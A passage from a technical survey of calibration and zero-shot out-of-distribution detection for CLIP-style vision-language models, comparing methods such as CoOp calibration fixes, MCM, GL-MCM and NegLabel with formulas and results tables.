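The choice of model could matter much more, because the models trained on LAION start out much worse calibrated than OpenAI's and CoTS would carry that error over. A sensible precaution is to first fit an ordinary temperature to the zero-shot model on some labeled images and use the corrected confidence as the reference.

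### Classes seen in tuning and new ones

Tuning on labeled images changes accuracy far more than TPT does, and it affects two groups of classes differently. In the usual test, researchers tune the prompt on half of a dataset's classes, then measure performance on these "seen" classes and on the remaining "new" ones. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, report these averages over eleven datasets for CoOp with ViT-B/16, in percent:

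| Method | Accuracy, seen | ECE, seen | Accuracy, new | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.50 | 3.58 | 74.30 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 81.00 | 6.35 | 68.32 | 12.45 |
| CoOp with temperature scaling | 83.06 | 2.96 | 66.92 | 9.45 |
| CoOp with ZS-Norm | 82.54 | 13.48 | 66.32 | 7.14 |
| CoOp with two extra loss terms | 82.58 | 2.93 | 69.28 | 4.79 |

Temperature scaling cannot change which label scores highest, so the different accuracies in the second and third rows must come from separate training runs. Differences of a point or two in this table are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

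Sharifdeen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that tuned models tend to be underconfident on seen classes and overconfident on new ones. On seen classes, tuning makes the model much more accurate, but the gap between its top two class scores does not grow enough to match. Tuning also changes this gap on new classes, but training never checks the change against images of those classes, and confidence rises while accuracy falls.

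The pattern has exceptions. On the seen aircraft classes, CoOp had an ECE of 25.7% and an accuracy of 35.2%. An underconfident model would need an average confidence below 10% to have this ECE, so CoOp was almost certainly overconfident on these classes.

ZS-Norm adjusts the tuned logits to resemble the zero-shot ones. It reduced calibration error on new classes but more than doubled it on seen classes, where tuning had raised accuracy by more than ten points and the zero-shot logits were therefore an outdated reference.

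A single temperature cannot correct overconfidence on one set of classes and underconfidence on another. Wang and colleagues found that CoOp had an ECE of 2.95% on seen classes and 13.84% on new ones. Fitting a temperature on the seen classes lowered the ECE on new classes only to 12.95%. Fitting it on the new classes lowered their ECE to 7.56% but raised the ECE on seen classes to 13.05%.

Their own repair, distance-aware calibration, gives each new class a separate correction. They noticed that tuning moves the text embeddings of new classes away from those of the seen ones, and that the model is most overconfident about the classes that end up furthest away. For a new label c, let $d_c$ be the average distance from its embedding to the five nearest seen labels with the original prompt, and $d'_c$ the same distance after tuning. When the model predicts c, the method multiplies all the logits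 by

$$\gamma_c = \exp(d_c - d'_c)$$

If the distance grows from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor is 0.67, and a lead of 3 logits shrinks to 2. For seen classes, the factor is 1. The method needs only the labels' text, so it works without images of the new classes. It cut CoOp's ECE on new classes from 13.84% to 7.00%.

Methods that were better calibrated to begin with gained less. For KgCoOp, a variant that keeps the learned prompt close to the hand-written one, the calibration error fell only from 4.36% to 4.32%. The problem also occurs with other kinds of tuning. When Wang and colleagues tuned both encoders in full, the ECE on new classes was 13.27%, and their correction reduced it only to 10.40%.

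Sharifdeen and colleagues try to prevent the problem during training by adding two terms to the loss. The first concerns the margin, meaning the correct label's logit minus that of its best rival. It rewards a large average margin, which counters underconfidence on seen classes, and penalizes margins that vary a lot between images. The second term is

$$\lVert \tilde{\boldsymbol{\mu}} - \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}} - \boldsymbol{\Sigma} \rVert_F^2$$

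where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ are the mean and covariance of the label embeddings with the original prompt, and the tilde marks the tuned ones. It keeps the center and overall shape of the group in place but lets individual labels move.

The second term appears to account for most of the reduction in ECE on new classes. With MaPLe on ten datasets, the average new-class ECE is 6.15% without either term, 6.15% with the margin term alone, and 4.48% with both. The margin-only figure is the average of the results for each dataset, but the paper prints 5.09%.

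Even after this fix, CoOp is less accurate on new classes than the untuned model and no better calibrated, so the original template is a better choice for those classes. MaPLe with both terms does slightly better than the untuned model, with 75.1% accuracy and an ECE of 4.2%, compared with 74.3% and 4.4%.

### Skipped updates and attacked images

Since most TPT updates do not correct anything, Jiang and colleagues skip those that look unnecessary. If the selected views agree with the original image, their method keeps the zero-shot prediction. Skipping 85% of the updates on ImageNet cut the running time from 7.8 hours to 2.6 and left accuracy at 69.0%, against 68.9% with none skipped. Calibration was only slightly better than with random skipping, with an ECE of 8.6% against 8.8%, averaged over different skipping rates on ImageNet and its variants.

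Deliberately altered images cause a different failure. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that tiny pixel changes designed to mislead CLIP often make it both wrong and more certain, so its zero-shot confidence can't be used to spot the error. They retrain the image encoder on attacked images, using a loss that rewards the correct label and also keeps the pattern and overall strength of the image-text similarities close to those of the clean image. An ordinary softmax would partly discard this information. Averaged over 16 datasets, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, and calibration under attack was better than with earlier methods of training on attacked images. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 64.5% to 54.2%.

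## Detecting unfamiliar images from the known labels alone

Even perfectly calibrated confidence is computed as if one of the listed labels were correct, so detecting images that fit no label requires a different score. The simplest such scores need only the label names, while many later ones also use images.

### The largest cosine

The most direct score is the image's highest cosine similarity to any label. If the list includes "dog" but not "truck", a dog photo should match "dog" better than a truck photo matches any label. It usually does, but the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

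An image's largest cosine with the known labels can be a misleading measure of how familiar the image is. Ming and colleagues found that nearly all of CLIP's cosines fall between 0.1 and 0.3, so small differences matter, and some images match text better in general than others. Suppose the known labels are "dog", "wolf" and "cat". A cluttered dog photo has cosines of 0.25, 0.19 and 0.19 with them, and a photo of a cow has 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25. The largest cosine ranks the cow as more familiar, although none of the labels stands out for it. Longer label lists make this worse because they give an unfamiliar image more chances to match a label by accident.

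### Maximum concept matching

The MCM score of Ming and colleagues uses a temperature τ of 1, which is a logit scale of 1:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_j)/\tau)}$$

The detector works in four steps:

1. Put each label into "this is a photo of a {label}" and embed the sentences.
2. Embed the image and compute its K cosines.
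3. Apply the softmax and keep the largest probability as the score.
4. If the score is at least λ, answer with the best label. Otherwise, reject the image as OOD.

The threshold λ is usually set so that 95% of in-distribution (ID) images score at or above it. Computing the score requires only the label names, but setting the threshold also requires some images whose classes are on the list, though not their individual labels. A new list needs a new threshold because the scores depend on the number of labels, K.

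A short derivation shows why MCM measures how far the best label stands out from the average. Let m be the image's largest cosine and $\bar{c}$ the mean of all K cosines. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(m) gives

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp(c_j - m)} \approx \frac{1}{K\,(1-(m-\bar{c}))} \approx \frac{1}{K}\,(1 + m - \bar{c})$$

Both approximations hold because the differences between cosines are small. In the example above, "dog" stands out by 0.04 for the dog photo and by less than 0.01 for the cow, so MCM correctly gives the dog photo the higher score.

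The next table compares the dog photo from earlier sections with an image that fits none of the three labels.

| Image | Cosines | m minus mean | MCM (scale 1) | Confidence (scale 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.027 | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| OOD | 0.24, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.007 | 33.6% | 57.6% |

A probability of 34.2% is far too low for a clear photo of a dog. But a detector uses only the order of the scores, and a threshold of 34% separates these two images.

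Both scales rank this pair correctly, but they can disagree on others. With the labels "husky", "malamute" and "cat", a husky photo might have cosines of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and a truck photo 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. At a scale of 100, the top label's probability is 87% for the truck and 50% for the husky. At a scale of 1, it is 34.0% for the truck and 34.4% for the husky. The higher scale may be right for calibration, since the husky photo matches both breeds equally well, but it wrongly ranks the truck as more familiar than the husky.

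The exact logit scale matters little once it is low. Ming and colleagues found similar results for temperatures from 0.5 to 100, or logit scales from 2 down to 0.01. This is because the score at temperature τ is approximately $(1 + (m-\bar{c})/\tau)/K$, which ranks images in the same order for any τ in that range.

### A theorem and its numerical check

Ming and colleagues also prove a condition under which MCM accepts no more OOD images than the largest cosine does. They assume that an OOD image has nearly equal cosines with all labels except perhaps the best one. More exactly, its second-highest cosine must be less than δ above the average of all its cosines other than the highest. MCM's false positive rate is then no higher if τ exceeds

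$$T = \frac{\lambda\,(K-1)\,(\lambda_0 + \delta - c_{(2)})}{K\lambda - 1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the threshold for the largest cosine and $c_{(2)}$ is the OOD image's second-highest cosine.

For a list of 100 ImageNet classes, the researchers estimated $\lambda_0$ = 0.26, δ = 0.03, $c_{(2)}$ = 0.23 and λ = 0.011 from plots of the scores. This gives

$$T = \frac{0.011 \times 99 \times 0.06}{1.1 - 1} \approx 0.65$$

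which is below the τ of 1 that they used. However, the denominator is a small difference between two similar numbers, so the result is very sensitive to λ. With λ = 0.0105, the denominator halves and T becomes 1.25, so the condition fails. An estimate read off a plot can't settle which side of 1 the bound is on.

Raising τ would not help much either, because the threshold λ then moves closer to 1/K and T grows roughly in proportion to τ. With these estimates, the condition in effect requires an ID image at the threshold to have a largest cosine at least 0.06 above its mean cosine. The formula also uses a single value for $c_{(2)}$, which differs between images. The measured results are better evidence for MCM than this check.

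### Where the softmax helps

Ming and colleagues tested both scores with CLIP's ViT-B/16 on several lists of known labels. The OOD images were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and a collection of textures. The table gives percentages averaged over these four collections. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small sets of ImageNet classes.

| Label list | AUROC, largest cosine | AUROC, MCM | FPR95, largest cosine | FPR95, MCM |
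|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 99.98 | 99.89 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Pet breeds | 99.95 | 99.62 | 0.14 | 1.70 |
| Dishes | 99.28 | 99.43 | 2.37 | 1.86 |
| ImageNet-10 | 99.46 | 99.78 | 2.22 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet-20 | 97.71 | 99.32 | 13.93 | 2.60 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 | 83.59 | 90.77 | 69.08 | 42.74 |

The softmax helps most on the varied ImageNet label lists. For pet breeds, the largest cosine does better, probably because a pet photo matches every breed fairly well. If a husky photo has cosines of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29 with three breeds and a truck photo has 0.20, 0.18 and 0.18, MCM rates the truck as more familiar. The softmax uses only the differences between cosines, so it discards the evidence that the husky photo shows a dog. The plain cosine is therefore also worth testing on a narrow list.

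With the full ImageNet list, MCM's FPR95 ranged from 31% on iNaturalist to 58% on textures. The larger ViT-L/14 lowered the average to 38.2%, and averaging the text embeddings of five templates reduced it further, to 35.2%. OpenAI's 80 templates did slightly worse than these five.

A detector trained on ImageNet did better in the same comparison. The researchers trained a linear layer on CLIP's image embeddings and scored images by their energy, $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, where $z_k$ is the layer's logit for label k. With ViT-B/16, this reached an AUROC of 92.3% and an FPR95 of 35.9%. The zero-shot version, which has no trained layer, does badly. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 82.2% for it. Raising every cosine by the same amount raises the energy, so the zero-shot score has the same weakness as the largest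 cosine.

### Image patches

A photo often shows a listed object together with unlisted ones. ImageNet's pictures of stretchers, for instance, usually include people. CLIP combines everything in the photo into a single embedding, which can make "stretcher" stand out less.

GL-MCM (global-local MCM) also looks at parts of the image. In *GL-MCM*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) take the features of the individual patches in the encoder's last attention layer, before the model pools them, and project each one into the space it shares with text. For ViT-B/16, this gives a 14-by-14 grid of patch embeddings. They compute an MCM score for every patch, keep the highest, and add it to the score of the whole image:

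$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + w \cdot \max_{i} S_{\text{MCM}}(\text{patch } i)$$

The method needs no images except those used to set the threshold, but the user has to choose the weight w. A larger w makes the detector more likely to accept pictures in which the listed object is small or appears with unlisted objects. Miyai and colleagues used 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for tests on COCO and Pascal VOC, in which every ID image also contained an unlisted object. GL-MCM lowered the FPR95 from 74.0% to 62.2% on COCO and from 38.9% to 31.1% on Pascal VOC.

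With the ImageNet list, the FPR95 fell on all four OOD collections, most on iNaturalist, where it went from 30.9% to 17.4%. The AUROC on textures dropped slightly. The patch score alone was much worse than MCM, with an average FPR95 of 73.6%. Comparing 196 patches with 1,000 labels creates many chances for accidental matches.

GL-MCM also gives direct evidence that detection and classification need different logit scales. When Miyai and colleagues raised the scale for the patch score from 1 to 100, CLIP's usual value, the AUROC on ImageNet fell from 91.5% to 84.7%.

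### The modality gap

MCM uses the text embedding of "dog" as the prototype for images of dogs, although CLIP places texts and images in different regions of the unit sphere. Hu and colleagues argue that this modality gap limits such detectors, no matter how well the prompts are worded.

The argument starts from the best possible class embeddings, the unit vectors that minimize the softmax loss on labeled images. Each is a weighted sum of image embeddings, with positive weights for images of the class and negative weights for the others, so it lies in the space that the image embeddings span. A text embedding may lie partly outside that space. If the part inside has length r, the squared distance between the text embedding and the best class embedding is at least 2(1 − r), which is 0.4 for r = 0.8.

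This bound may be zero in practice. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images almost certainly include 512 with linearly independent embeddings, which would span the whole 512-dimensional space of ViT-B/16 and make r equal to 1. Distance alone also doesn't harm detection, since a shift that changes an image's cosines with all labels equally cancels in the softmax. Detection suffers when text embeddings misplace some labels relative to others, which the theorem does not measure.

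Using average image embeddings instead of label text doesn't always improve detection. Ming and colleagues tried a detector that measures an image's Mahalanobis distance from the average embedding of each class, which accounts for how much the features normally vary. Its AUROC on ImageNet was 73.1%, far below MCM's.

Hu and colleagues instead start with the text embeddings and adjust them as test images arrive. When an image has a high MCM score, their method treats CLIP's label probabilities as provisional labels and moves the class embeddings slightly to fit them. These adjustments get smaller as more images arrive. The method needs a stream of unlabeled test images, and an image's score depends on the images before it. An OOD image that scores highly can pull a class embedding in the wrong direction.

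In tests of the version that uses only the known labels, the adjustment lowered the FPR95 from 32.2% to 7.5% on iNaturalist and from 58.5% to 42.5% on textures. However, the AUROC on Places fell from 90.3% to 88.6%. The main version, which also uses negative labels, does much better.

### Earlier layers of the image encoder

MCM uses only the output of the encoder's last layer. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) also passes the outputs of earlier layers through CLIP's final projection, computes an MCM score for each, and averages the scores over a chosen set of layers. The last layer was usually the best single layer, but combinations did better, which makes sense if different layers make different mistakes.

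The method chooses the layers without OOD images. For each combination that includes the last layer, it computes the average scores of unlabeled ID images, sorts them into a histogram, and calculates the entropy

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin b. It keeps the combination with the lowest entropy, whose ID scores are the most tightly grouped. With ViT-B/16 and the ImageNet list, the FPR95 on textures dropped from 57.3% to 25.5%, but on SUN it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, another recent contrastive model, benefited less reliably than CLIP.

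Low entropy is a weak criterion, because a score that is identical for every image has zero entropy but detects nothing. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) refines it for medical images by combining the entropies of histograms with different bin sizes. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) compared both entropy rules with ordinary MCM on microscope images of tissue, using a medical version of CLIP. On the harder OOD images, the AUROC was 29.1% with the original rule, 54.6% with the refined one and 47.3% with MCM, so none was much better than guessing.

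The derivation of MCM suggests why it failed here. The test had only one ID class, described by ten synonymous prompts, so MCM could measure only whether one synonym matched the image better than the other nine, which has little to do with whether the tissue is familiar.

CLASP, published in November 2026, keeps more of the information:

1. It picks layers that add information about the image beyond what the layers already chosen provide.
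2. It records the cosine of every prompt at those layers, not just the largest.
3. It adds 32 numbers that summarize the image embeddings.
4. It fits a Gaussian distribution to these values on unlabeled ID images and rejects images that lie far from it.

With 1,815 ID images of tissue, CLASP reached an AUROC of 87.5% on the same test. A similar distance computed from the image embeddings alone reached 80.5%, and with a second medical model it scored higher than CLASP, 73.0% to 70.6%, so prompts are not the main source of the gain. Many of these OOD images also differ both in what they show and in how a laboratory produced them. On chest X-rays with findings that were not on the list, CLASP reached only about 65%.

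The best layers may also differ from image to image. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) leave CLIP unchanged and train a small network, called a router, to choose layers for each image. Their method, Voyager, trains the router on a few ID images per class and on web images of things that are not on the label list. The router learns to choose layers that give the ID images high scores and the web images low ones. Voyager finds the web images by searching Wikimedia Commons for nouns at least two steps away from every listed label in WordNet.

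With the ImageNet list, Voyager's average FPR95 was 18.9%, compared with about 33.5% for the best fixed set of layers. Much of the improvement came from the web images, since replacing them with crops from the ID images raised the FPR95 to 26.7%. Some of the web images may resemble the plants and scenes in the benchmark, so the gain could be smaller for other kinds of OOD images.

### Combining frozen and tuned encoders

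Users who have labeled images can tune CLIP on them, but the tuned model may give high scores to unfamiliar images. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, November 2026) introduced MM-Log, which keeps the original model as a check. Each image gets one embedding from the frozen encoder and one from a tuned copy, and each label gets one from the original prompt and one from a learned prompt. The method adds up the four image-text cosine similarities for each label and computes the energy score from the sums.

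The table shows how the result on the four ImageNet test collections depends on which cosines enter the sum.

| Cosines in the sum | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image, frozen text | 90.7% | 42.6% |
| Tuned image, tuned text | 89.7% | 45.9% |
| Both of the above | 90.0% | 46.6% |
| Tuned image and frozen image, each with tuned text | 94.6% | 21.4% |
| All four | 95.7% | 18.5% |

Adding the scores of two separate models did not help. Most of the gain came from comparing the frozen image embedding with the tuned text. Tamang and colleagues explain that an OOD image may wrongly match a known label through the tuned image encoder, but it must also match the tuned text through the frozen encoder. Training uses the summed scores, so the pairings of frozen and tuned embeddings also affect what the tuned parts learn, which may account for some of the benefit.

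They also prove that the sum cannot exceed 4 cos(α/2), where α is the angle between the frozen and tuned embeddings of the image. When α is 60 degrees, the limit is 3.46. But four cosines of 0.3, typical of a good match in the original CLIP, add up to only 1.2. The limit would rarely constrain sums that small, so the measurements are again stronger evidence than the proof.

### How much the extra data helps

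The following results are all for ViT-B/16 with the full ImageNet list, averaged over the same four OOD collections.

| Method | Data used by the score, besides label names | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 90.8% | 42.7% |
| GL-MCM | None | 91.5% | 35.3% |
| Adjusted class embeddings (Hu and colleagues) | Unlabeled test images | 92.1% | 30.5% |
| Fixed set of layers (Meza De la Jara and colleagues) | Unlabeled ID images | 93.5% | 30.7% |
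| Voyager | ID images and web images | – | 18.9% |
| MM-Log | Labeled ID images | 95.7% | 18.5% |

Small differences in this table mean little. MCM's FPR95 varies between 42.3% and 43.9% across these papers, and MM-Log's had a standard deviation of 4 points over three training runs. GL-MCM's AUROC advantage over MCM also nearly disappeared in Hu and colleagues' results (90.9% against 90.8%), although its FPR95 was still about 9 points lower.

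The larger differences depend on which data a method uses. Using unlabeled images lowers the FPR95 to about 30%, and training on ID images, with or without web images, lowers it to below 20%. Even then, nearly one in five OOD images gets a label from the list.

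## Detecting unfamiliar images with negative labels

MCM detects unfamiliar images using only the list of known labels. A photo of a truck is easier to reject if the list also contains a label that matches it, such as "truck" or "wheel". Several detectors therefore add negative labels and measure how much of the softmax probability goes to them. They differ mainly in where the negative labels come from, and so in what the user has to know beforehand.

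### Naming or guessing the unknown classes

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) gave CLIP the names of the OOD classes. Their score is the total softmax probability of the known labels. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as the known labels and images from CIFAR-10 as OOD, adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised the AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%. The researchers reached about 96% when they sorted such images themselves. For photographs of house numbers, adding the single label "number" raised the AUROC from 93% to 99.7%.

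This works only if someone knows what the unfamiliar images will show. The owner of a wildlife camera may expect people and vehicles, but few users can list everything that might appear.

*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced ZOC, which generates negative labels from each image. A text decoder trained on COCO captions generates a description from CLIP's image embedding. ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words at each position in the description and uses them all as negative labels for that image. These labels don't need to include the correct word. For one photo of a boat, they did not include "boat" but still fitted the photo better than the known labels, which were "airplane", "automobile" and four animals.

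On five small benchmarks, ZOC averaged an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 87.3% for CLIP's largest softmax probability. But ZOC also generates words for familiar images, and these can take probability away from the correct label. This happened with a photo of an espresso, which was on the list of known labels, when the decoder produced "coffee". Such near-synonyms are more likely when the list is longer. ZOC also depends on its decoder being able to produce words for whatever the image shows.

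### Mining a dictionary

NegLabel needs neither the names of the OOD classes nor a caption generator. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, choose one fixed set of negative labels from WordNet:

1. Take WordNet's nouns and adjectives, tens of thousands of words, as candidates.
2. Put every candidate and every known label into the template "The nice {label}." and embed the sentences.
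3. For each candidate, compute its distance to every known label, defined as the negative of their cosine, and take the 5th percentile of these distances. With 1,000 known labels, this is roughly the distance to the 50th nearest one.
4. Keep the 10,000 candidates with the largest values.
5. Divide them into 100 groups of 100.
6. For each test image, compute the known labels' share of the softmax in every group, and average the 100 shares.

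With s for the logit scale, $\tilde{\mathbf{t}}_j$ for the embedding of negative label j, and $G_1$ to $G_{100}$ for the groups, the score is

$$S(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{g=1}^{100} \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_k))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_k)) + \sum_{j \in G_g}\exp(s\cos(\mathbf{v},\tilde{\mathbf{t}}_j))}$$

The mining takes a few minutes and happens once per list. Scoring an image then adds about a millisecond.

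The groups limit the effect of accidental matches. The next table uses the dog and truck photos from the first section, with cosines of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25 for the dog and 0.20, 0.17 and 0.15 for the truck. Negative labels that do not match have a cosine of 0.20 with the dog photo and 0.15 with the truck photo.

| Photo | Matching negative labels | Score, all 10,000 together | Score, 100 groups |
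|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | None | 70% | 99.6% |
| Dog | One, by accident, at 0.33 | 5% | 98.6% |
| Truck | One, at 0.25 | 0.5% | 60% |
| Truck | One in every group, at 0.25 | 0.007% | 0.7% |

A single accidental match can lower only one of the 100 shares, so the dog photo keeps its high score. A correct match also affects only one share, so the truck gets a very low score only if negative labels in many groups fit it. This is one reason to use so many words. On ImageNet, grouping lowered the FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

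NegLabel uses CLIP's usual logit scale of 100, although MCM works best with a scale near 1, because NegLabel adds up many labels. At a scale of 1, the sum over a list depends almost entirely on the list's average cosine, so one well-matched word among thousands hardly changes it. At a scale of 100, the best matches make up most of the sum. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the true names of the OOD classes on ImageNet, as Fort's team had done, the AUROC was 84.9% at a scale of 1 and 96.9% at 100.

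### What the negative labels add

Jiang's team measured the averages in the table using ViT-B/16, all 1,000 ImageNet labels and the usual four OOD collections. They rebuilt ZOC for this test with a newer caption generator and used ChatGPT to filter out words that resembled ImageNet labels.

| Source of negative labels | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 90.82% | 43.93% |
| Words generated for each image (ZOC) | 81.79% | 85.19% |
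| 10,000 random words from WordNet | 92.01% | 34.69% |
| 10,000 mined words (NegLabel) | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| True names of the OOD classes | 96.88% | 14.69% |

NegLabel closes about three fifths of the gap between MCM's FPR95 and the FPR95 obtained with the true names. Its FPR95 is lower than that of the previous section's detectors that use unlabeled images (roughly 30%), but higher than that of the detectors that train on familiar images (19%). Even random words give half of the improvement in FPR95.

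The FPR95 differed widely between the collections in this average: 1.9% on the plants of iNaturalist, 20.5% on SUN, 35.6% on Places and 43.6% on textures. ImageNet has many labels for animals and food but few for plants, so WordNet's many plant names are far from the known labels and close to the iNaturalist images. Scenes from Places, by contrast, often contain objects that have ImageNet labels.

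Negative labels also fix MCM's weakness on narrow label lists, because the score can then compare the known labels with unrelated words. NegLabel lowered the FPR95 from 7.1% to 0.1% when the known labels were bird species, and from 1.7% to 0.1% when they were pet breeds.

The method's performance depends on the choice of dictionary. With 10,000 words mined from the titles of English Wikipedia articles instead of WordNet, the AUROC on ImageNet was 88.2%, lower than that of MCM, which uses no negative labels. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as robust across dictionaries. A large dictionary may well contain the names of the OOD classes, but they consider this fair if the dictionary is large enough. They compare it to testing CLIP on zero-shot tasks even though its training data may have included relevant examples.

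### Why more labels help, and when they stop helping

Jiang's team explains the benefit of a long list of negative labels with a simplified detector that only counts matches. A negative label matches an image if their cosine similarity is above a threshold, and the detector treats images with many matches as unfamiliar. If each of M labels matches independently with probability p, the count has a binomial distribution with mean Mp and standard deviation $\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$.

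Suppose that a familiar image matches 1.0% of the negative labels and an unfamiliar one 1.2%.

| Negative labels | Average count, familiar | Average count, unfamiliar | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.2 | about 1 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12 | about 3 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 120 | about 10 | 91% |

The difference between the averages grows in proportion to the number of labels, M, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of M. With 100 labels, the difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, and the detector does only slightly better than chance. With 10,000 labels, the difference is about two standard deviations.

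Real words do not match independently. An image that matches "fern" will probably match "frond" and "bracken" too, so the three matches together are little more informative than one. If the matches of any two labels have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the count is

$$M\,p(1-p)\,\big(1+(M-1)\rho\big)$$

With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 labels, the last factor is about 101, which raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 100. The difference of 20 matches is then a fifth of a standard deviation again. At this correlation, even an endless list of labels would do no better than 100 independent ones. Jiang and colleagues extend their proof to labels with different matching probabilities but still assume independence. They acknowledge that new words eventually overlap in meaning with earlier ones.

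The paper's experiments suggest that the overlap begins with relatively few words. With randomly chosen words, the AUROC was 90.3% for 100 words, 92.0% for 10,000 and 92.2% for 50,000. If the words were independent, going from 100 to 10,000 should make the separation between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images ten times as large, measured in standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, these AUROCs would correspond to an increase of about 8%. The experiments don't test the theory in isolation, because the full score also uses the known labels.

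Counting matches alone, with the 10,000 mined words and a cosine threshold of 0.25, gave an average AUROC of 78.1% and only 62.0% on Places. The full score without groups averaged 93.8%. Counting therefore explains only part of NegLabel's success, which depends on comparing the known and negative labels for the same image.

With mined words, the AUROC rises from 89.6% for the 200 words farthest from the known labels to 94.2% for 10,000, then falls to 92.7% for 50,000. The farthest words match hardly any image, familiar or not, while the words added later are close enough to the known labels to match familiar images.

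### Negative labels that match familiar images

*NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) examines familiar images that this kind of detector rejects. It uses CSP, a 2024 successor to NegLabel that combines WordNet's adjectives with general nouns to make labels such as "pinnate-leaved item". The table shows four ImageNet photos for which a negative label scored higher than the correct one.

| Correct label | Cosine | Best negative label | Cosine | Problem |
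|---|---|---|---|---|
| daisy | 0.319 | blue-eyed african daisy | 0.348 | A kind of daisy |
| beach | 0.275 | costa rica | 0.315 | A proper name |
| bee | 0.302 | tickseed sunflower | 0.319 | Both are in the photo |
| necklace | 0.289 | pinnate-leaved item | 0.291 | Both describe the object |

At a logit scale of 100, "costa rica" gets about 55 times the probability of "beach". The photo was taken elsewhere, but many web pictures with "Costa Rica" in the caption probably show beaches.

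NegLabel's distance rule helps to explain how an African daisy can end up on the negative list. The rule uses the 5th percentile of a word's distances to the known labels, which leaves out the 50 or so nearest of 1,000 labels, so a word can mean almost the same thing as one of them and still count as distant. Using only the nearest label would be stricter, but Jiang's team found that it worsened the FPR95 from 25.4% to 26.8%. Cosine similarity alone also doesn't show whether a word names a subtype of a known label or something related to it.

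NegRefine therefore asks a language model whether each negative label is a proper noun and whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten most similar known labels. If either answer is yes, the label is removed. The filter removed 1,749 proper nouns, including "budapest" and "golden gate bridge", and 307 subcategories, such as "tandoor", a kind of stove. Together these made up almost a quarter of the list. Ansari and colleagues argue that removing the proper nouns does no harm, because an unfamiliar photo of Tobago can still match "island". They did not use WordNet's hierarchy to find subcategories because it has gaps. For example, it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" rather than below it.

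Filtering cannot help with the bee on the sunflower, since "tickseed sunflower" is a perfectly good negative label. For such photos, NegRefine joins a known label and a negative one into a single text:

1. Find the five known labels and the five negative labels that best match the image.
2. Form all 25 combinations, such as "bee and tickseed sunflower".
3. Compare each combination with its negative label alone, using a two-way softmax.
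4. Take the highest result, double it and add it to the ordinary score.

With $\mathbf{t}_{kj}$ for the embedding of known label k joined to negative label j, the highest result is

$$S_{\text{MM}}(\mathbf{v}) = \max_{k,j} \frac{\exp(s\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_{kj}))}{\exp(s\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_{kj}))+\exp(s\cos(\mathbf{v},\tilde{\mathbf{t}}_j))}$$

In the bee photo, the cosine rises from 0.319 for the flower alone to 0.344 for the flower and bee together, which gives a score of 92%. If adding "bee" had made no difference, the score would have been 50%. The margin for error is modest, however, because in one example with an unfamiliar image, adding an irrelevant known label still raised the cosine by 0.016, enough for a score of 83%.

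Ansari and colleagues tested the methods with ViT-B/16 on four OOD collections that contain few or no ImageNet objects. The average FPR95 was 52.6% for MCM, 35.1% for NegLabel, 34.5% for CSP and 30.1% for NegRefine. NegRefine's filter and combined texts contributed about equally to its improvement. On NINCO, a hand-checked collection and the hardest of the four, NegRefine accepted 62% of the unfamiliar images.

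### A second text encoder for "no"

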